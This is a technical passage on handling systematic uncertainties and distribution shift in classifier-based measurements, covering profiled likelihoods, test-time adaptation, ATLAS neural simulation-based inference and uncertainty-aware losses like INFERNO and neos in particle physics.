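3. Compare the two histograms for each candidate signal strength μ.

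Profiling then keeps the best z for each μ. The function to minimise is

−log L(μ, z) = Σⱼ [μSⱼ(z) + Bⱼ(z) − Nⱼ(z) log(μSⱼ(z) + Bⱼ(z)) + log Nⱼ(z)!] + (z − z₀)²/(2σ²).

The only difference from the ordinary binned likelihood is that the observed counts Nⱼ now depend on z. The measured features of an event stay fixed, but its score changes with the trial value, so the event can move from one bin to another. In the two-feature example, an event with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0 has a score of 0.88 if the trial drift is 0, 0.5 if it is 1, and 0.12 if it is 2. Ghosh and colleagues point out that the factorial term, which was constant when the counts were fixed, must therefore be kept in the fit.

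Suppose the true drift is 1 and a user observes 10,000 examples, half from each class. The histogram has only two bins, for scores above and below 0.5.

| Trial δ | Observed above 0.5 | Expected with equal classes | Share of class +1 that would explain the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6,110 | 5,000 | 63% |
| 1 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 50% |
| 2 | 3,890 | 5,000 | 37% |

If the user knows that the classes are equally common, only δ = 1 fits. If the share of class +1 is the quantity to be measured, all three rows fit perfectly, and the two bins cannot be used to distinguish a drift from a change in the class shares. The calibration term helps to separate the two. If a calibration gave δ = 1 with an uncertainty of 0.1, a trial value of δ = 0 adds 50 to −log L, whereas a 68% interval allows an increase of only 0.5. Finer bins also help, because a drift moves the peaks of both classes, while a change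 in the shares changes their heights.

A conditioned score can also help the fit determine z. In the rotating example of Ghosh and colleagues, a classifier trained at 45 degrees responds the same way to data at 0 and 90 degrees, so a fit based on its scores finds both angles equally likely. With the conditioned classifier, a fit to data generated at 90 degrees rules out the low angles. The conditioned classifier also gave narrower intervals for μ than the other methods when z was far from its nominal value.

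Because the counts move with z, histograms at two values of z are different summaries of the same data, and their probabilities are not strictly comparable. Suppose that at one trial value all 100 observed events fall into one bin, where the simulation predicts 100. At another value they split evenly between two bins, where it predicts 50 each. Both predictions match the data exactly, but the Poisson formula gives the first histogram a probability of 4.0% and the second 0.3%. The fit would select the first value only because its scores separate the events less. This matters little if the bin contents change gradually with z, and a fit without bins can avoid it.

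Some measurements use no histogram and only count the events that pass a threshold. It is impossible to determine z from this single count. Ghosh and colleagues accept that if the uncertainty on z is large, a classifier that depends less on z may be the better choice for these measurements.

### Estimating the shift from unlabelled data

A user who only wants labels can estimate the shift from a batch of unlabelled examples and give the estimate to the conditioned classifier. In the two-feature example with equally common classes, the mean of x₁ is the shift δ, so the average of x₁ over n examples estimates δ with variance 2/n. Using this estimate instead of the true shift raises the classifier's error from 7.9% to about 8.9% with 10 examples and 8.0% with 100.

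The estimate fails if the classes are not equally common. With 70% positives, the mean of x₁ is δ + 0.4. A user who assumes they are equally common will subtract 0.4 from x₁ even if the sensor has not drifted, which raises the error from 7.9% to 10.4%.

Test-time adaptation, which updates a trained network on the unlabelled inputs it receives in use, often depends on the same assumption. Many image networks rescale their internal features with means and variances recorded during training, and a simple form of adaptation replaces these with the statistics of the current batch. In the two-feature example, this means centring each feature on its batch mean. If every example in the batch belongs to class +1, as might happen with consecutive frames of a video, centring removes the information about the class and puts half of the examples on the wrong side of the boundary.

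Another form of adaptation makes the network's predictions more confident by minimising their average entropy. This relies on examples being rare near the boundary between the classes, and on the network starting close enough to that boundary to find it. Suppose the user adjusts only the threshold b in the rule x₁ + x₂ > b, starting from b = 0, and the classes are equally common. If the drift is 1, minimising the entropy moves b to 1, which restores the 7.9% error. If the drift is 2, it moves b down, away from the correct value of 2, until the classifier assigns everything to class +1, and the error rises from 25.1% towards 50%. Entropy falls in both cases, so the user can't detect the failure from entropy alone.

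Label-shift correction assumes the opposite of the drift estimate, that only the class shares have changed. The user first estimates the new share π of positives by correcting the count of positive predictions with the old error rates. If the classes were equally common in training, the user then multiplies each example's odds of being positive by π/(1 − π). With 70% positives and no drift, this correction recovers the right share and moves the threshold to −0.42, which lowers the error from 7.9% to 7.0%. But if the sensor has drifted by 1 and the classes are still equally common, the method attributes the drift to a change in class shares. It gives the same wrong estimate of 63% positives as before and lowers the threshold when it should raise it.

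A joint fit can separate the two changes if x₂ is known to be stable. The mean of x₂ is then 2π − 1, and the mean of x₁ − x₂ is δ whatever the class shares are. The table gives the error rates in large batches.

| True change | No correction | Subtract the mean of x₁ | Label-shift correction | Joint fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drift of 1, equal classes | 12.8% | 7.9% | 15.7% | 7.9% |
| No drift, 70% positives | 7.9% | 10.4% | 7.0% | 7.0% |
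| Drift of 1, 70% positives | 8.4% | 10.4% | 12.9% | 7.0% |

Each single correction works when its assumption holds and does worse than no correction when the other change has occurred. The joint fit handles both changes but assumes that x₂ is stable. If x₂ drifts up by 0.4 while x₁ is stable and the classes are equally common, the fit estimates 70% positives and a drift of −0.4 in x₁. The error is 15.1%, compared with 8.7% without correction.

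### Importance weighting and density ratios

Importance weighting is a method for covariate shift, a change only in how common each input is. Each training example gets the weight

w(x) = p_new(x) / p_old(x),

where p_new and p_old are the densities of inputs in the new and old domains. In the earlier example with two kinds of input, where A inputs grew from 50% to 70% of the data, the weights are 1.4 for A and 0.6 for B. The weighted training set contains 66% positives, which is the true share in the new data.

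The method does not help with a drifting sensor if the classifier is flexible. The weight at x multiplies both terms of the loss at that point, so the ideal score stays the same, and the two-feature classifier's error at δ = 1 remains 12.8%. Weights change the learned rule only if the classifier is too simple, or too strongly regularised, to fit every region of the inputs equally well.

Large shifts also make the weights very uneven, so a few examples dominate. For one Gaussian feature with a standard deviation of 1, shifting the mean by d divides the effective number of training examples by exp(d²). A set of 10,000 examples then has an effective size of about 3,700 at d = 1, 180 at d = 2, and 1 at d = 3. Weighting cannot make up for inputs that occur in the new data but never in the old data.

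The user can find the weights without estimating either density. A classifier trained to tell equal numbers of new and old inputs apart has the ideal score s(x) = p_new(x)/(p_new(x) + p_old(x)), so

p_new(x) / p_old(x) = s(x) / (1 − s(x)).

The same formula turns any classifier that separates two simulated samples into an estimate of their density ratio. Physicists can use such ratios to calculate the likelihood of each event without a histogram.

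### From one nuisance parameter to hundreds

Ghosh and colleagues demonstrated the conditioned classifier with a single nuisance parameter and expected it to extend easily to several. The ATLAS Collaboration (2024), in *An implementation of neural simulation-based inference for parameter estimation in ATLAS*, judges it infeasible to condition on all the parameters of a real analysis. This is partly because Ghosh and colleagues could rescale energies in existing events and recompute the features, but many other uncertainties require new simulations. ATLAS typically has only three samples for each parameter, one at the nominal value and one at each end of the range z₀ ± σ. It has none in which several parameters change together. A grid with three values for each of 127 parameters would have about 4 × 10⁶⁰ points, whereas changing one parameter at a time takes 255 samples.

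ATLAS therefore trains separate networks for each source of uncertainty and multiplies their effects. Let zₖ be the k-th nuisance parameter, scaled so that 0 is nominal and ±1 is one standard deviation. The density of events at x is

p(x|μ, z) / p_ref(x) = [1/ν(μ, z)] Σ_J f_J(μ) ν_J [p_J(x) / p_ref(x)] Πₖ G_J(zₖ) g_J(x, zₖ).

The sum runs over the physical processes J that contribute events. For each process, ν_J is the expected number of events at nominal settings, and f_J(μ) describes how that number changes with the signal strength. The ratio p_J(x)/p_ref(x) compares the process with a fixed reference sample. Each nuisance parameter adds a factor G_J for the change in the number of events and a factor g_J for the change in their distribution. The total expected number, ν(μ, z), normalises the result.

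Classifiers supply all the density ratios. To find g_J at zₖ = +1, ATLAS trains networks to distinguish nominal events from events simulated at +1, then converts their average score s to a density ratio with s/(1 − s). It repeats this at −1. The method uses a fixed sixth-degree polynomial to interpolate between these values and an exponential beyond them. The networks therefore have to learn the effect of zₖ only at the two simulated values.

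Such networks are called surrogates because they stand in for simulations that nobody has run at other values of z. Multiplying the effects of different sources assumes that the sources act independently. If one shift makes a certain kind of event 20% more common and another makes it 10% more common, the formula predicts a 32% increase when both occur. ATLAS makes the same assumption for whole bins in its histogram fits.

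The likelihood of the full data set is the product of the event densities, a Poisson factor for the total number of events, and a Gaussian factor for each calibration. The reference density does not depend on μ or z, so it cancels when the fit compares parameter values. The data also stay the same for every trial z, which removes the problem with the moving histograms. ATLAS calls the method neural simulation-based inference.

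A poor network does more damage here than in a histogram fit. If the score serves only to sort events into bins, simulation shows how many events to expect in each bin, and a badly trained classifier costs precision but does not bias the result. If the score supplies the likelihood itself, an error in the score becomes an error in μ. ATLAS therefore averages large ensembles of networks trained on different random subsets of the data, and it applies several checks:

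- Reweighting one sample by the estimated ratio should reproduce the distribution of the other, including for quantities that the networks did not receive as inputs.
- Among events with a score of 0.7, 70% should come from the first sample.
- A new classifier should be unable to distinguish the reweighted sample from the real one, so its AUC should be 0.5.
- The fit should recover the correct μ from simulated data made at many different values of μ.

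### The ATLAS measurement

ATLAS applied the method to real collisions in *Measurement of off-shell Higgs boson production in the H*→ZZ→4ℓ decay channel* (2024). A Higgs boson normally has a mass near 125 GeV, but collisions occasionally produce one "off-shell", with a much larger effective mass. Comparing the rate of these events with the rate of ordinary ones gives an indirect measurement of the Higgs boson's width, which is inversely related to its lifetime. ATLAS looked for decays into two Z bosons, which then decay into four leptons (electrons or muons).

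This measurement suits the method because signal and background interfere. The signal grows in proportion to μ, but the interference grows as √μ and is negative overall. For the main production process, the expected density of events is

(μ − √μ) S(x) + √μ F(x) + (1 − √μ) B(x),

where S and B are the densities for signal and background alone, and F is the density for the full process, interference included, at μ = 1. The features that best reveal a small μ differ from those that best reveal a large one, so no single score is ideal throughout the range. The event-by-event likelihood adapts to each μ, just as a conditioned score adapts to each z.

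The fit used 14 measured features and 127 nuisance parameters. Each density ratio came from 100 to 700 networks. A separate network could not distinguish the reweighted simulations from the originals, and the fit recovered the right μ over a wide range. It also did so when ATLAS simulated the largest background with the program Powheg instead of Sherpa. In the real data, no nuisance parameter moved significantly from its calibrated value. ATLAS set the limits of its intervals by simulating many experiments, because the usual large-sample rule does not hold when interference gives the likelihood two minima.

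| Result | Earlier histogram analysis | Event-by-event likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Expected significance | 0.5σ | 1.3σ |
| Observed significance | 0.8σ | 2.5σ |
| Observed μ | 0.79 (+1.21, −0.77) | 0.87 (+0.75, −0.54) |

Both analyses used the same collisions. The significance is the number of standard deviations by which the data disfavour the absence of off-shell Higgs bosons. The expected values are fairer to compare, because the observed 2.5σ is partly luck. If the standard theory is right, about 11% of experiments should give a result at least this strong. Combining this result with a second decay channel gave an observed significance of 3.7σ. Adding the ordinary Higgs events gave a width of 4.3 MeV (+2.7, −1.9). The earlier analysis gave 4.4 MeV (+3.1, −2.3), so the new interval is about 15% shorter.

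The measurement shows that an event-by-event fit with more than a hundred nuisance parameters is practical. It is weaker evidence that the method handles systematic shifts better, because systematic uncertainties contributed little to the total uncertainty. Random fluctuations alone gave an uncertainty on μ of +0.73 and −0.50, and the systematic uncertainties raised this to +0.75 and −0.54. ATLAS also reports that the main systematic uncertainties had similar effects in the old and new analyses. Most of the gain must therefore come from using more of the information in each event and adapting to each value of μ.

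### Proton structure

Systematic uncertainties matter more in a test described in *Proton Structure from Neural Simulation-Based Inference at the LHC* (Barrué, Benato and colleagues, 2026). A proton contains quarks and gluons, and the aim is to measure how the gluons share the proton's momentum. The test uses ten million simulated collisions that produce a pair of top quarks, mostly when two gluons collide. Seven coefficients describe the gluon distribution, and 20 nuisance parameters describe the shifts, including 12 for the energy scale and resolution of jets.

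The surrogates resemble those of ATLAS but have a built-in dependence on z. For most sources, the factor by which a shift changes the density of events at x is

exp(z₁Δ₁(x) + z₂Δ₂(x) + …),

where a network supplies the functions Δₖ(x). The factor is always positive and equals 1 at z = 0. Barrué and colleagues add squared and mixed terms where the effects are less regular, as for two arbitrary scales in the theoretical calculation, which they vary by a factor of two in each direction. They train one network for each class of effects.

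The method also assumes that the effects of the shifts and of the gluon distribution multiply. Barrué and colleagues argue that this assumption is milder for individual events than for bins. A bin averages over events that may respond differently to a shift, so a change in the gluon distribution can alter the bin's average response.

For comparison, they fitted the same simulated data in 16 bins of two variables, with the same nuisance parameters. The event-by-event fit's uncertainty on the gluon distribution was 0.3 to 0.7 times the binned fit's, and about half on average. Part of this gain comes from the extra information in the event-by-event fit, which used 16 features instead of two.

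At a momentum fraction of about 0.1, including the systematic uncertainties doubled the uncertainty of the binned fit but had a much smaller effect on the event-by-event fit. The event-by-event result with all systematic uncertainties included was about as precise as the binned result with none. Barrué and colleagues attribute this to the extra information in individual events, which lets the data constrain the nuisance parameters more tightly.

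This advantage depends on how accurately the surrogates describe real shifts. Barrué and colleagues measured it on data from the same simulation as the surrogates, so the true shift always had a form that the fit could model. They also call their model of the uncertainties heuristic. They divided the jet energy uncertainty by detector region with an ad hoc rule and ignored backgrounds that make up about 5% of such events in a real analysis. They expect the advantage to persist in real data, but their test cannot show how large it would be.

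### The cost of simulation and validation

All these methods need simulations at several values of z, and the number of networks grows quickly. The ATLAS method requires one ensemble for each process, each nuisance parameter and each direction of the shift. Applied as described, it would need 2,000 ensembles for ten processes and 100 uncertainties. The demonstration in *An implementation of neural simulation-based inference for parameter estimation in ATLAS* had only three processes and two uncertainties, one of which changed the shape of the distributions. Even so, its networks, 500 to an ensemble, took about 4,000 hours of GPU time. In the fit, maximising the likelihood once takes on the order of ten minutes for a few thousand events and ten hours for a few million, and memory use grows from about 1 to 100 gigabytes.

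Validation is hardest for small shifts. Barrué and colleagues tested one of their surrogates by training a new classifier to distinguish nominal events from events with both theoretical scales doubled. Its AUC was 0.508 before reweighting and 0.5 afterwards, within the range they found by shuffling the labels 1,000 times. The surrogate passed, but there was little difference to remove. ATLAS also notes that when a shift is very small, the networks' scores are close to 0.5 for every event and the checks reveal less. Small errors can still matter in a large data set, because the likelihood adds up the contributions of all events.

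Checking one surrogate at a time also doesn't test how they combine. ATLAS suggests reweighting simulated events to shift several parameters together and checking that the intervals still behave well. But the reweighting relies on the same product formula, so it cannot reveal an interaction that the formula omits. Detecting one would require a new simulation with several parameters changed at once.

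### Constraints on z that are too tight

A fit that uses more information about each event constrains both μ and z more tightly. This helps if the model of the shift is right. If the model is too simple, the fitted uncertainty on z can be too small, which makes the interval for μ too narrow.

Suppose a calibration gives the drift δ in the two-feature example to within 0.1. A fit that also uses x₁ − x₂ in 10,000 unlabelled examples gives an uncertainty of 0.014, about seven times smaller. The smaller uncertainty is justified only if x₂ is perfectly stable. If x₂ has drifted by 0.05, the estimate of δ is off by three and a half times its stated uncertainty.

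The danger is greatest for uncertainties without a true value of z, such as the difference between the simulators Pythia and Herwig. A fit that interpolates between the two can still return z = 0.3 ± 0.05, but the narrow range does not measure how far both simulators are from reality. The scales in the proton study raise a similar problem. Physicists conventionally vary them to guess the size of the terms missing from the calculation. Even if the data favour one scale, the missing terms may not have the form that a change of scale would give them.

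ATLAS recommends checking whether the fit constrains any nuisance parameter more tightly than its calibration did, or moves it far from its calibrated value. If a parameter looks suspicious, the analyst can split it into several independent ones. For example, if the whole detector shares a single jet energy scale, well-measured jets in one region constrain the scale everywhere, and giving each region its own scale prevents this. Ghosh and colleagues suggest a similar check that reverses the usual profiling, in which the analyst keeps the best μ for each z and sees how narrow the resulting curve is. These checks can expose a constraint that is too tight, but the analyst still has to decide how tightly the data could constrain z.

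## Loss functions that include the uncertainty

The remedies described so far train a classifier to separate classes, sometimes with an added penalty, and leave the measurement until afterwards. An uncertainty-aware loss instead estimates the measurement's final uncertainty, including the part caused by systematic shifts, and training minimizes this estimate instead of classification error. This works only when the goal is to measure a number, such as the signal strength μ, so it does not apply when a hospital needs a label for each scan.

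### Good separation can give a poor measurement

Suppose an analyst measures μ by counting the events that pass a selection and subtracting the expected background, which is uncertain by 5%. The statistical error on μ is the square root of the total count divided by the expected number of signal events. The background uncertainty adds an error of 5% of the expected background, divided by the expected number of signal events. The two errors are independent, so the total error is the square root of the sum of their squares.

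| Selection | Signal | Background | Statistical error on μ | Error from the background | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 900 | 0.316 | 0.450 | 0.550 |
| B | 50 | 250 | 0.346 | 0.250 | 0.427 |

Selection A has the smaller statistical error, so an analyst who ignored the background uncertainty would choose it. But selection B has the smaller total error, as it does whenever the background uncertainty exceeds about 1.9%. B's advantage grows with more data, because only the statistical error shrinks. With ten times as much data, the total errors are 0.461 for A and 0.273 for B. Cross-entropy has no term for the 5% background uncertainty, so minimising it cannot determine which selection gives the better measurement.

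### From the likelihood to the loss

Wunsch, Jörger and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal statistical inference in the presence of systematic uncertainties*, derive the loss from the binned likelihood that physicists already use in their fits. Take one nuisance parameter z, measured in standard deviations from its nominal value of 0. The expected count in bin j is

nⱼ = μSⱼ + Bⱼ + zΔⱼ,

where Δⱼ is the change in the count when z rises by one standard deviation. As before, −log L adds up a Poisson term for each bin and a calibration term, here z²/2.

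Training uses no real data. It sets the observed count in each bin to the count expected at μ = 1 and z = 0, which physicists call the Asimov data set. A fit to these counts returns exactly μ = 1 and z = 0, so only the curvature of −log L around that point matters. The more sharply it curves, the more precise the fit. The second derivatives form the Fisher information matrix, with entries

F_μμ = Σⱼ Sⱼ²/nⱼ, F_μz = Σⱼ SⱼΔⱼ/nⱼ, F_zz = 1 + Σⱼ Δⱼ²/nⱼ.

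The inverse of this matrix approximates the variances and covariances of the fitted parameters. By the Cramér–Rao inequality, no unbiased estimate can have a smaller variance, and a maximum-likelihood fit reaches this limit in large samples. The μ entry of the inverse is

V = 1 / (F_μμ − F_μz²/F_zz),

and V, or its square root, is the loss. Selection A is a single bin with Δ = 45, which gives F_μμ = 10, F_μz = 4.5 and F_zz = 3.025. V is then 0.3025, the square of 0.550. Each further nuisance parameter adds a row and a column to the matrix.

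The subtracted term, F_μz²/F_zz, is the information lost because z is unknown. It vanishes if a shift changes the bins in a way that looks nothing like the effect of extra signal. Minimising V therefore decorrelates μ from z only as far as doing so improves the measurement. As Wunsch and colleagues point out, the user no longer has to tune the strength of the decorrelation by hand.

The loss can also separate events that cross-entropy scores the same. Suppose selection A contains two kinds of event, each with 50 signal and 450 background events. A shift of one standard deviation adds 45 background events of the second kind and none of the first. Both kinds have the same signal fraction, so an ideal cross-entropy classifier gives them the same score. They then share a bin, and the total error is 0.550. Giving each kind its own bin leaves the statistical error at 0.316 but lowers the total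 error to 0.409.

### Getting gradients through a histogram

Training a network requires the derivative of the loss with respect to every weight, but a loss computed from histogram counts has no useful derivative. Suppose a small change in the weights moves an event's score from 0.42 to 0.43, inside a bin that runs from 0.4 to 0.5. No count changes, so the derivative is zero. If the score crosses a bin edge instead, two counts jump and the derivative does not exist.

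De Castro and Dorigo (2018), in *INFERNO*, get around this by spreading each event over several bins. Their network has one output fᵢ per bin, and the share of an event that bin i receives is

exp(fᵢ/τ) / Σₖ exp(fₖ/τ).

The constant τ, called the temperature, sets how evenly the event is spread. If two outputs are 2.0 and 1.8 and the others are negligible, the shares are 55% and 45% at τ = 1. At τ = 0.1, the value de Castro and Dorigo used, they are 88% and 12%.

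*neos* (Simpson and Heinrich, 2022) keeps a single score and replaces each event with a small Gaussian centred on the event's score. Each bin receives the part of the Gaussian that lies between its edges. For example, an event 0.01 below an edge puts 42% of its weight above that edge if the Gaussian's standard deviation is 0.05, but only 2% if it is 0.005. Narrow Gaussians reproduce the true histogram closely but make the gradients erratic, while wide ones give stable gradients but biased counts.

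The loss also differs in neos, which minimizes the expected CLs, a modified p-value that physicists use to decide whether data exclude a hypothesis. Computing it requires fitting the nuisance parameters at every training step. The best-fit values satisfy a known equation, so differentiating that equation gives how they change with the network's weights, without differentiating through the steps of the fit.

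Wunsch and colleagues keep the histogram and replace only its derivative. For each bin, they use the derivative of a Gaussian centred on the bin, with a standard deviation of half the bin's width. The loss is therefore exact at every step, but the direction of each update is approximate.

The choice of substitute for the histogram's derivative affects training. The CMS Collaboration (2025), in *Development of systematic uncertainty-aware neural network trainings for binned-likelihood analyses*, found that the Gaussian derivatives of neighbouring bins interfere, so events in the middle of the histogram hardly move. CMS replaced them with a straight line inside each bin and zero outside it. A cruder substitute passes the gradient back as if the histogram were not there, and it made the scores collapse into two bins. After 1,000 steps, the expected uncertainty was no lower than before training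 with the new loss began.

All these methods need large batches, because the loss describes a whole data set instead of adding up the errors on single events. De Castro and Dorigo used 2,000 events per step, compared with 64 for cross-entropy, and Wunsch and colleagues used the full training set. Simpson and Heinrich report that training took about three times as long as with cross-entropy, even in a small example.

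### Results on simulated examples

De Castro and Dorigo tested INFERNO on a mixture with an expected 50 signal events and 1,000 background events, each described by three features. The background has two unknown shape parameters, one that shifts the mean of the first feature and one that changes how fast the distribution of the third feature falls off. Because the formulas for both classes are known, a fit of the full likelihood gives the best achievable result. The table shows the expected uncertainty on the number of signal events.

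| Unknown properties of the background | Cross-entropy | INFERNO | Full likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.99 | 15.51 | 14.71 |
| Shift of the first feature | 18.94 | 16.79 | 15.52 |
| Both shape parameters | 23.94 | 16.95 | 15.65 |
| Both, with outside constraints | 21.54 | 16.89 | 15.62 |
| Both, with outside constraints, and the amount (to 10%) | 26.71 | 18.68 | 16.89 |

Cross-entropy is slightly better when nothing is unknown and much worse when both shape parameters are unknown. Better classification would not close the gap, since the exact optimal classifier in the third row has an uncertainty of 24.93, slightly larger than the trained network's.

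The improvement also depends on which shifts the loss includes. When both shape parameters were unknown but the loss included only the first, the uncertainty was 21.41, so most of the gain was lost. The loss uses the curvature at the nominal values of the nuisance parameters, which could be a weakness if the true values differ. De Castro and Dorigo tested the version trained with both shape parameters over a range of true values, and it still worked well.

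The toy test of Wunsch and colleagues resembles the two-feature example. The signal has its mean at (0, 0) and the background at (1, 1), and the nuisance parameter shifts only the background, along the second feature. The 68% interval for μ was 0.89 wide with cross-entropy and 0.75 with the new loss, compared with 0.72 for a fit to the two features themselves. The new loss also reduced the correlation between μ and the nuisance parameter from 64% to 13%.

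They then used simulated Higgs events with a 10% uncertainty on the momentum that appears to be missing from a collision. The network did not receive this momentum as an input, but the shift also affected the three features it did receive. The new loss made the interval for μ 12% narrower than cross-entropy did, and the correlation with the nuisance parameter fell from 69% to 4%. About half of the improvement also appeared when they trained with the new loss but left the nuisance parameter out, so that half cannot come from handling the shift. Dividing the cross-entropy score into more bins left the correlation at about 66% on average, because more bins cannot separate events that have the same score.

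Cross-entropy with augmentation is simpler than an uncertainty-aware loss and can perform nearly as well. Simpson and Heinrich compared four losses on two-dimensional Gaussian data, averaging over seven training runs. Their own method, neos, gave the best expected CLs, and INFERNO gave the smallest uncertainty on μ. Cross-entropy with augmentation performed similarly to neos, and early in training it had a smaller uncertainty on μ. Anyone proposing an uncertainty-aware loss should therefore compare it with augmentation as well as with a classifier trained only on nominal data.

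### The CMS study of Higgs bosons

The CMS study applied the loss to a much more complicated problem, the measurement of Higgs bosons that decay into two tau leptons. It reused the description of the data from a published CMS analysis, restricted to collisions from 2017 in which one tau decayed to an electron and the other to hadrons. This subset has 224 nuisance parameters: 127 for experimental effects, 50 for theory, and 47 for the limited number of events behind each predicted histogram. The study kept 86 of them, mostly those that change the shapes of distributions, and dropped all 47 for limited event numbers. It used the same 86 to evaluate the cross-entropy network. Both networks were small, with 14 input features and one hidden layer of 100 nodes.

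The new loss is hard to minimise from a random start, because early in training it tends to push all scores into a few central bins. To avoid this, Wunsch and colleagues first trained for 30 steps on the statistical uncertainty alone. CMS instead trained for 300 steps with cross-entropy, which spread the events across the histogram, and then switched to the new loss. After the switch, the expected uncertainty settled within about 100 steps on Wunsch and colleagues' toy problem.

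CMS first combined all the signals into one class and all the backgrounds into another. The new loss reduced the expected uncertainty on μ by 25%, from +0.62 and −0.60 with cross-entropy to +0.47 and −0.44. The statistical part rose slightly, from ±0.29 to +0.31 and −0.30, so the improvement came entirely from the systematic part, which fell from about 0.54 to 0.34.

Part of this gain arose because the network trained with the new loss relied less on visible mass, the mass calculated from the detected decay products of the two taus. The largest single uncertainty concerned a correction to simulated Z bosons that decay into electrons or muons, and decays to two electrons look similar to the signal in visible mass. The effect of this uncertainty on μ fell by nearly 60%.

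The original analysis sorted events into seven classes, five for backgrounds and two for ways of producing a Higgs boson. In gluon fusion, two gluons combine to make the Higgs boson. In vector boson fusion, two quarks each emit a W or Z boson, and these combine. The new loss does not depend on which output of the network collects which class, so training could mix up the classes without any penalty. CMS therefore minimised

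Σₛ Δμₛ + ω(C − C₀),

where Δμₛ is the expected uncertainty on signal s, C is a form of cross-entropy and C₀ is its value after pre-training. The weight ω is adjusted during training so that the classes stay about as well separated as they were at the start. It is zero whenever the separation is better than that.

The table gives the expected uncertainties, with the statistical part in brackets.

| Signal strength | Cross-entropy | Uncertainty-aware loss | Reduction |
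|---|---|---|---|
| All Higgs production | +0.49, −0.47 (±0.30) | +0.42, −0.40 (±0.29) | 15% |
| Gluon fusion | +0.81, −0.77 (±0.38) | +0.71, −0.68 (+0.38, −0.37) | 12% |
| Vector boson fusion | +0.85, −0.81 (+0.81, −0.78) | +0.73, −0.67 (+0.71, −0.66) | 16% |

The gain for gluon fusion came from reducing the systematic part of the uncertainty. For vector boson fusion, the uncertainty was almost entirely statistical to begin with, and the gain came from reducing that part. CMS explains that cross-entropy rewards separating all seven classes from each other, while the measurement only requires precise values for the two signals. The 16% therefore comes from aligning the loss with the measurement, and is little evidence of robustness to shifts.

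Sorting the backgrounds into classes may provide much of the same protection as the new loss. With cross-entropy, the interval for all Higgs production was 1.22 wide with two classes and 0.96 with seven. With the new loss, the widths were 0.91 and 0.82. Different backgrounds respond differently to shifts, so a classifier that separates them already gives the fit some of the necessary information.

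All these results are expected uncertainties, calculated from an Asimov data set. CMS did not fit the collisions it had observed, although more than 80% of the predicted background comes at least partly from recorded data. The omission of the 47 parameters for limited event numbers also matters, because a network trained to avoid the other uncertainties could rely on bins in which few events support the prediction. It is unclear how much of the gain would remain if the fit included those parameters.

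### Recorded collisions and reusable measurements

In *Application of Inferno to a Top Pair Cross Section Measurement*, Layer, Dorigo and Strong (2023) tried INFERNO on real collisions, using 2011 data that CMS had made public. Their result is not an official CMS measurement. They chose to reproduce a published analysis of top-quark pairs that decay to a tau lepton and jets because systematic uncertainties dominated it.

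With only the jet energy scale uncertain, the expected interval for μ was 14% narrower with INFERNO than with cross-entropy. The correlation between μ and the energy scale weakened from −0.42 to −0.10. When they included all the relevant uncertainties and fitted the real data, the gain was smaller:

| Analysis | Observed μ | Systematic uncertainty | Statistical uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published CMS analysis | 0.94 | ±0.19 | ±0.08 |
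| Reproduction with cross-entropy | 0.99 | +0.25, −0.19 | ±0.09 |
| Reproduction with INFERNO | 1.02 | +0.23, −0.18 | ±0.09 |

INFERNO reduced the systematic uncertainty by about 7%. Layer and colleagues explain that most of the uncertainties in this analysis change only the total number of events. Both reproductions have larger systematic uncertainties than the published analysis, which they attribute to different methods of calculating them. The calculation method thus affected the systematic uncertainty more than the choice of loss did.

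Outsiders can't easily use a trained score to test a new theory, because predicting its histogram requires a precise detector simulation, which usually only the experiment has. *An Optimal Observable Machine for reinterpretable measurements in high-energy physics* (Mohr, Quiroga Triviño and colleagues, 2026) extends the CMS loss to address this. Its method trains two networks together, one on the properties of simulated particles before they reach the detector and one on the detector's reconstruction of them. A response matrix R converts the first network's histogram into the second's, and the likelihood includes R, so the loss accounts for blurring by the detector. An extra penalty discourages scores for which R depends on the assumed value of μ. Experimenters can then correct their measured histogram for the detector's effects and publish it, and theorists can compare it directly with their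 predictions.

Mohr and colleagues tested the method on simulated collisions, measuring the signal from toponium, a short-lived bound state of a top quark and its antiquark. In a first test without the extension, the uncertainty-aware loss gave a smaller total uncertainty than cross-entropy with the same 29 features, although the statistical part rose slightly. The cross-entropy network relied most on the reconstructed mass of the top-quark pair, while the uncertainty-aware network relied more on the angular separation of the two leptons, which is less sensitive to the jet energy scale.

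### Uncertainties in the total amount of background

CMS argues that its training cannot reduce the effect of a pure normalisation uncertainty, which multiplies the whole background by an unknown factor. This factor changes every bin by the same proportion, so moving events to other bins does not help. This seems to contradict the counting example, where choosing selection B reduced the effect of a 5% uncertainty of exactly this type.

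The contradiction disappears if the analyst fits a histogram instead of a single count. Suppose selection B consists of the events in selection A with the highest cross-entropy scores. A fit with one bin for these events and another for the rest of A has a total error of 0.426, slightly smaller than that of selection B alone. The cross-entropy score was good enough, but reducing it to a single count discarded information. If there is one background with a known shape, the ideal cross-entropy score preserves all the information about the amounts of signal and background, so no other loss can do better given enough bins.

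If only one of several backgrounds grows, however, the shape of the total background changes, and an uncertainty-aware loss can use that change. CMS therefore kept a few important normalisation uncertainties among its 86 parameters.

### When the model of the uncertainty is wrong

An uncertainty-aware loss makes the network rely more on events that are little affected by the uncertainty, according to the model of that uncertainty. If the model is inaccurate, the network may rely on the wrong events. CMS warns of a case in which the simulation describes some feature badly, but an unrelated uncertainty happens to be large enough to cover the discrepancy. Training may then favour a region where that uncertainty is small but the discrepancy is not, so the stated uncertainty no longer covers it.

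Random errors in the estimated shifts cause a similar problem. Suppose the shift really adds 5% to the background of both kinds of event in selection A. The analyst estimates each shift by comparing 800 simulated background events at the nominal setting with 800 at the shifted one, which gives a statistical error of about 5 percentage points. The estimates could easily come out as 0% and 10%. Minimising V would then put the two kinds in separate bins and give a stated total error of 0.409. But in repeated experiments the fitted μ would scatter by 0.589, and the "68%" interval would contain the true value only about 51% of the time. Without the split, the stated error would have been 0.550, which is correct.

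A fresh simulated sample can expose this error. On average, new estimates of the two shifts would both be 5%, and the apparent gain would disappear. CMS guarded against it by evaluating its networks on events they were not trained on. It also repeated the training 100 times with different random starting weights, quoted the median result and showed the spread. Neither check detects a mistake in the physics of the model, because all the samples would share it.

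CMS advises that the model of the uncertainties be well defined and physically motivated. The published analysis behind the study compared its predictions with real events outside the measurement region and applied corrections, usually below 10%. An analyst should repeat such comparisons with the newly trained score, since training may have moved the measurement to a region that earlier comparisons did not test closely. Layer and colleagues compared the INFERNO output in real and predicted events and found good agreement. But a mismatch that looks like extra signal could pass this test, because the fit would absorb it into μ.

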